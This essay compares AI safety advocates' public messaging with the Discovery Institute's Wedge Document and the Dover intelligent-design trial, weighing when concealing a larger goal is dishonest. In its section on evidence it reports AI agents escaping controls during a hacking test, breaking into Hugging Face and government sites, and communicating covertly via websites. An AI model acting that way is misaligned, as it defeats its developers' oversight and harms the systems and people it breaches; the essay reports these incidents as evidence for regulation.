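AI safety groups' written records are at least as exposed as the Institute's were. OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits in 2025, and Jason Kwon defended the subpoenas by citing "transparency questions" about funding and coordination. The movement also publishes a great deal without any subpoena. In September 2026 the blogger DataRepublican announced a map of the whole network in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*. The post's early examples are published opinions, including a think tank's estimate of the moral weight of different animals, under which 32 shrimps count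 for as much as one person. DataRepublican conceded that the researchers did not claim to establish absolute worth. A White House memo nonetheless accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families", according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

Opponents can embarrass the AI safety movement with things it never hid, much as the Dover parents' lawyers used Phillip Johnson's magazine articles. In 2026, though, Congress mostly sought records from AI companies, so any documents resembling the tobacco files may come from the developers rather than their critics.

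### How suspicion spreads to third parties

The Dover board had to answer for a memo that none of its members had seen. People near the AI safety movement are now similarly asked to answer for documents they haven't seen, although no court requires it.

Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the student newspaper The Stanford Review, claimed to have found a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown. The article begins with the disclosure on 21 July 2026 by OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Representative Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days later, and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared on 28 July. Wang traced the leaders of Guidelight AI Standards, one of two nonprofits that had helped with the letter,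 to effective altruism. For one leader, Page Hedley, the evidence includes an account on the movement's forum since 2015, a 2016 conference talk and a job at a charitable funder.

This shows that the organizers knew one another and shared a worldview, but not that any of them hid an aim. The letter had acknowledged help from both nonprofits, and people who had worried about such an event for years would be expected to respond quickly to the break-in. Wang adds that Anthropic ranks high among the donors to Lieu, a Democrat, and to Jay Obernolte, a Republican who introduced another AI bill the same day. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so such rankings combine donations from employees and company political committees. The donations may have influenced the bills, but both men also had an obvious reason to act that week.

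Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, was treated the same way. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), described him as a long-time believer in AI doom who had joined the industry and then chosen when to speak out, with help from an experienced network. Goertzel also accepted that Coxon's fear seemed sincere. If so, his complaint is about planning and publicity, and Coxon had concealed very little by the time he posted.

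The case of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is more serious because officials and companies rely on its findings. Leahy and Alfour attacked its scaling policies as too mild when it was still called ARC Evals. Three years later, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacked it from the other side, calling experts like these "ostensibly neutral". It pointed out that METR's chief executive had advocated open borders and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the federal government.

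At the Dover trial, Richard Thompson asked Forrest whether she believed in the immortality of the soul, and the parents' lawyer objected under a federal rule against using religious belief to attack a witness's credibility. Judge Jones noted that the rule still allows evidence of bias. By that standard, METR's links to people who fear AI are a fair reason to check its work, and its chief executive's opinions on immigration are not. The rule doesn't bind newspapers or politicians, but suspicion of METR has had limits in practice. Twelve days before the Foundation published its article, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, relied on an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, when he opened an inquiry into OpenAI.

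Some AI safety groups draw suspicion through their own conduct as well as by association. Irreplaceable, a campaign launched in August 2026 to organize student walkouts, wants a pause in AI and public control of it. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* found that the campaign named no donors and that one of its strategists also worked for the Center for AI Safety. An announcement to effective altruists described the campaign as originating from that organization. Irreplaceable was open about what it wanted, but students joining what looks like a grassroots campaign would probably want to know who started it.

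### A worry that its holders had already published

The Discovery Institute's religious aims were on record, but mainly in places that school boards did not read. By contrast, newspapers around the world reported the 2023 statement on extinction, whose signers also included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. Coxon's post in September 2026 drew 170 million views by DataRepublican's count. The Dossier claims that the campaign to slow AI "exposed the doomers' agenda", but its evidence is Coxon's post and an essay that Amodei published himself.

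The public would therefore learn little new from a leak about the movement as a whole, though a leak could still reveal what a particular group wants from governments.

Even the most drastic demand of AI safety advocates is now public. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an American ban on superintelligence, and the MP Alex Sobel introduced a British one. Ji (2026), in *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London*, objected that the sponsors' press materials had not mentioned ControlAI, which wrote the British bill and advised on the American one. Ji first claimed that ControlAI drafted both bills, then published a correction, which also acknowledged that Sobel had thanked ControlAI in the House of Commons. Lobby groups often help write bills, and their role should be easy to find, but these bills state their aim openly.

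Public opinion has also changed how much advocates can gain by moderating their message. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes a similar figure of 64% from the pollster David Shor, who also found that voters ranked AI only 22nd among 39 issues. Legislators may find warnings of extinction less strange than advocates feared in 2023.

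Mowshowitz reports that Casar came to take the danger seriously through Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Soares, who used to struggle for lawmakers' attention, said that about six members of Congress had dropped in on a meeting he had planned with one. These accounts give some support for bluntness, but they come from people who already favoured it. The events they describe also followed the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, so they do not show that the book would have had the same effect three years earlier.

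However, popularity does not distinguish the two cases. Nearly half of Americans believed in recent creation when the memo leaked, so the Institute's aim had many sympathizers, but public schools could not lawfully promote that aim.

### No rule against the motive

Under the Lemon test, a religious purpose was enough to strike down a policy. No comparable rule covers AI laws. Suppose a state required companies to report AI accidents, and a leaked email then showed that the law's main backers wanted to stop all work on advanced AI. A court would ask whether the state had the power to require the reports and whether the requirement violated anyone's rights. If a company argued that compulsory reports infringe its freedom of speech, the judge would mostly weigh the state's need for the information against the burden on the company. Purpose matters in some other constitutional disputes, such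 as claims of racial discrimination, but an accident-reporting rule is unlikely to lead to one.

The Dover board could not have saved its policy by being honest about its purpose, because that purpose, promoting religion, was unlawful. Legislators, however, could say in the first sentence of an AI bill that it is meant to prevent human extinction, since protecting people's lives is among the most ordinary reasons for a law. Saying so might lose them votes, but it would not give a judge a reason to strike the bill down. A closer comparison than Dover is Justice Scalia's example of a law to feed the hungry, passed by people acting on religious conviction. In both cases, the backers' deeper reason goes further than the law does, but the law serves a purpose that nobody disputes.

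Intelligent design's supporters had a legal reason to keep God out of their public case, whereas AI safety advocates who leave extinction out of theirs have only a political one. The advocates therefore have less excuse than the Discovery Institute had, but they would also lose less if the omission came to light.

### Many groups with conflicting aims

The Wedge Document was one Center's plan, and it named the people who would carry it out. AI safety advocates have no equivalent. Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, distinguishes those who think the public already cares and needs a channel from those who think the public has to learn to care. Others have concluded that lobbying officials no longer works. Leicht opposes building a mass movement because he thinks it could throw AI policy into chaos.

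Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits quieter advocacy with the Biden administration's executive order of October 2023, the UK's AI Security Institute, and the testing and transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act, but calls these gains fragile given the change of administration in Washington. People who helped with the executive order and people recruiting students for walkouts disagree about what to ask for and how to ask. Some advocates work at Anthropic, which builds the systems that others want to stop. AFP reported that members of the effective altruism movement describe it as having no leader or spokesperson, and that one rejected the idea that it is monolithic.

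AI safety advocates belong to different factions, so it is unreasonable to read one group's memo as everybody's plan. But these divisions may not protect any group's reputation. The Discovery Institute had opposed the Dover policy, and its reputation still suffered along with the school board's. Opponents of AI safety already treat its factions as one network, and shared funders make that easier.

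### The evidence behind each cause

Jones could rule firmly against intelligent design because scientists had almost uniformly rejected it. In praising its professor Kenneth Miller, Brown University (2016) described the trial as a takedown of the theory's "pretense of scientific relevance".

Biologists agree in rejecting intelligent design, but AI researchers have no consensus for or against the claim that AI poses an extinction risk. Signatures cannot settle the question, since the Discovery Institute also collected them from scientists who doubted Darwin. Its list did not include the leading figures in evolutionary biology, however, while several of the most prominent people in AI signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so the dispute over AI divides leading figures in the field.

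In October 2025, Salvaggio compared a conference on AGI to "a church service for someone else's faith". He called the evidence that current systems are heading toward AGI flimsy, but said the people who worry about it are well-meaning experts, not frauds. He also described the technology as fragile and far from outsmarting people, a view that has become harder to hold since AI agents broke into real companies. His other worry, that talk of superhuman AI leads people to trust systems they shouldn't, does not depend on how capable the systems are.

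Other critics accept more of the premise. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, takes long-term risks seriously in its position paper but objects that superintelligence gets outsized attention when existing models already need rules. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that supporters of a slowdown cannot explain why going slower would make anyone more careful. It makes an exception only for Yudkowsky, who wants to wait until people have found ways to make humans more intelligent. The objection is serious because someone could accept that AI may kill everybody and still doubt that a halt would lead to better decisions than people would make now.

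The fear of extinction is also a forecast, and nobody can test it directly without risking extinction. It shares this weakness with the claim that a designer made the flagellum, which can't be tested directly either. But some steps in the forecast can be tested, including whether AI systems act outside the limits their developers set and whether the developers manage to stop them.

AI companies repeatedly failed to contain their agents in 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*, OpenAI's models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet during an internal cybersecurity test and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic and Meta later reported breaches by their own agents. Reuters found that OpenAI's agents had also used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites to communicate without permission.

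Three House Democrats listed further cases in a letter to the heads of five AI companies, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet (*ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti*). They wrote that in June an OpenAI agent had reached confidential data in an Australian government health portal and that OpenAI had not reported it promptly. Agents had also gained unauthorized access to the websites of American agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission. They wrote that these would be serious cybercrimes if a human had been responsible.

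This evidence does not depend on what safety advocates want. The companies disclosed many of the breaches themselves, against their commercial interest, and Hugging Face, a victim, had no reason to invent a breach. Even Wang, who accuses effective altruists of exploiting the break-in, treats it as a fact. In the Dover case, the Institute's side had no finding that its opponents had reported against their own interest.

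Some of the details come from safety groups. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) notes that Hawley's letter cited the investigation by METR and Redwood. Casar complained that OpenAI had given "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access", and that the investigators could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. Anyone who distrusts METR has grounds to discount its account of how the agents behaved, but not to doubt that the break-in happened. Casar and Hawley both wanted more disclosure from OpenAI, and Hawley accused the company of redacting important details.

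The incidents are strong evidence for the modest demands, such as a duty to report break-ins, because opponents cannot easily argue that break-ins do not happen. Support for investigating the incidents also came from well outside the movement. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that 51 members had signed letters asking the two companies for explanations. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, called for an examination of systemic failures with a view to regulation.

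The incidents are weaker evidence for extinction risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, so they were using the skills it called for on targets it did not allow. The attack shows that a leading company failed to contain its own systems and did not fully understand what they were doing, but not that more advanced systems would try to kill anyone or could succeed. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% before July had good reason to raise that figure, but the incidents alone cannot show by how much.

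### Why the Institute's defence failed

The Discovery Institute's defence sounds much like the one above. Its "So What?" commentary said that its goal was public and that only the evidence mattered. It also said that everyone tries to persuade others, and that the ACLU and the National Center for Science Education had plans for influencing people too.

Thompson tried the same argument on Forrest in court, having her read aloud the principles of a secular humanist council and then suggesting that humanists were doing what she accused the intelligent design movement of doing. According to the transcript in the Talk.Origins Archive, she answered that they were "not promoting a religious view as science". Everybody has motives, and most groups have strategies. The Institute's problem was that its public description of the theory left out something that mattered to the audience's decision, because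 a school may teach a scientific theory but may not promote a religious one.

The claim that everything was public was true only for part of the audience. The Discovery Institute itself said that the memo made the theory's favourable implications for theism "known to potential supporters". Parents in Dover were not potential supporters in that sense. The appeal to evidence failed because a court examined the evidence and found very little. Even if the evidence had been better, purpose would still have been relevant under the law of the time.

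AI safety advocates have a stronger defence on publicity, but each can rely only on their own statements. Amodei can point to the warning about extinction that he signed in 2023. A policy analyst who has never said or written anything similar can't use Amodei's signature to show that a senator knew what the analyst thought. On evidence, the defence would succeed for incident reporting and security standards. For a halt, it would end in an honest disagreement between experts, still a much better result than intelligent design got at Dover.

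But the defence may fail outside court, where nobody has to hear the evidence as Jones did. Forlini reports that the Pentagon's official account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric". Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown. Motives matter more in politics because voters and officials cannot easily check claims about AI, so they rely more on what they think of the person making them.

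So far the attacks do not seem to have reduced public concern, and Forlini writes that hostility to AI appears to have grown since they began. But Coxon's resignation and new reports of breaches came in the same weeks and may have contributed, and people can worry about AI without trusting the groups that warn about it. New critics also raise the more conventional suspicion of self-interest. *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* (Wilcox, 2026), published the week after Anthropic sold shares to the public, accused the company of a years-long campaign to rig the industry's rules in its favor. A company that profits from selling AI will find it harder to persuade people that only the evidence matters, even if its founders are sincere.

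### An invented example

In an invented example, a group sends a state legislature a public brief asking for a law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents within ten days. The brief argues that officials now learn of break-ins mainly when companies choose to disclose them. In a grant proposal that month, the group tells a foundation that incident reporting is "the first step towards a halt" in the development of more advanced AI. A year later, somebody posts the proposal online.

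The leak would not change the reasons for the bill or its effects. Officials would still learn about break-ins sooner, and legislators who voted for reports would not have committed to a halt. The reports could hurt the group's larger cause, because a few years with little to report would make a halt look unnecessary. A curriculum that presented only objections to evolution could not have hurt its backers' cause in this way.

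Readers will probably judge the group according to what they already think about AI. A commenter on *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, a post about advocates who hold back their real views, wrote that people tend to find an advocate truthful enough only when they agree with the advocate's underlying position. One way to check for this bias is to imagine an industry lobby in the same situation, whose brief asks Congress for light federal rules while its board papers call those rules the first step towards blocking every state law on AI.

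Suppose first that the group told only the foundation about its larger goal. Even if everything in the brief is true and the group believes all of it, the group has still concealed that goal from the legislature. This matters because a legislator might want to know that the same people will be back next year with a larger request. The fault is real but not grave, and the case for the bill could survive the leak.

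Keeping quiet about a goal can also hurt a group when nothing leaks. A commenter on *You're an AI expert, not an influencer*, a post advising experts on how to speak in public, argued that audiences are very good at guessing an unstated position and often assume the worst. If so, the group may lose trust over a goal more extreme than its own. This is only one commenter's judgement, but it fits the way Sacks and others have treated the mildest safety proposals.

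Suppose the group had told its supporters about the halt in public newsletters but still left it out of the brief. This two-audience messaging is better than silence because the group was willing for others to find out, and the leaked proposal would reveal little new. But opponents could print the newsletter and the brief side by side, as critics did with Johnson's articles, and a legislator who had read only the brief would have some reason to feel misled. The group could have avoided most of this by adding one sentence to the brief saying that it also favours a halt and that the bill does not require one, though this might have lost it a few votes.

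Finally, if a legislator asks the director at a hearing whether the bill is a first step towards stopping AI, and the director says no, the proposal proves that the answer is a lie. The bill would be as useful as before, but its sponsor might well drop it, and legislators would have good reason to doubt the group on technical questions they cannot check themselves. The lie would probably also hurt other groups that had been honest.

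The director might instead reply that the bill would not halt anything. That is true, but the director knows the legislator is asking whether the group hopes for a halt, so the reply is nearly as bad as lying. The Institute's spokesmen similarly answered a different question when they said that their theory did not rest on the Bible. The director could honestly say that the group does hope for a halt, and that the legislator can vote for the reports and against the halt.
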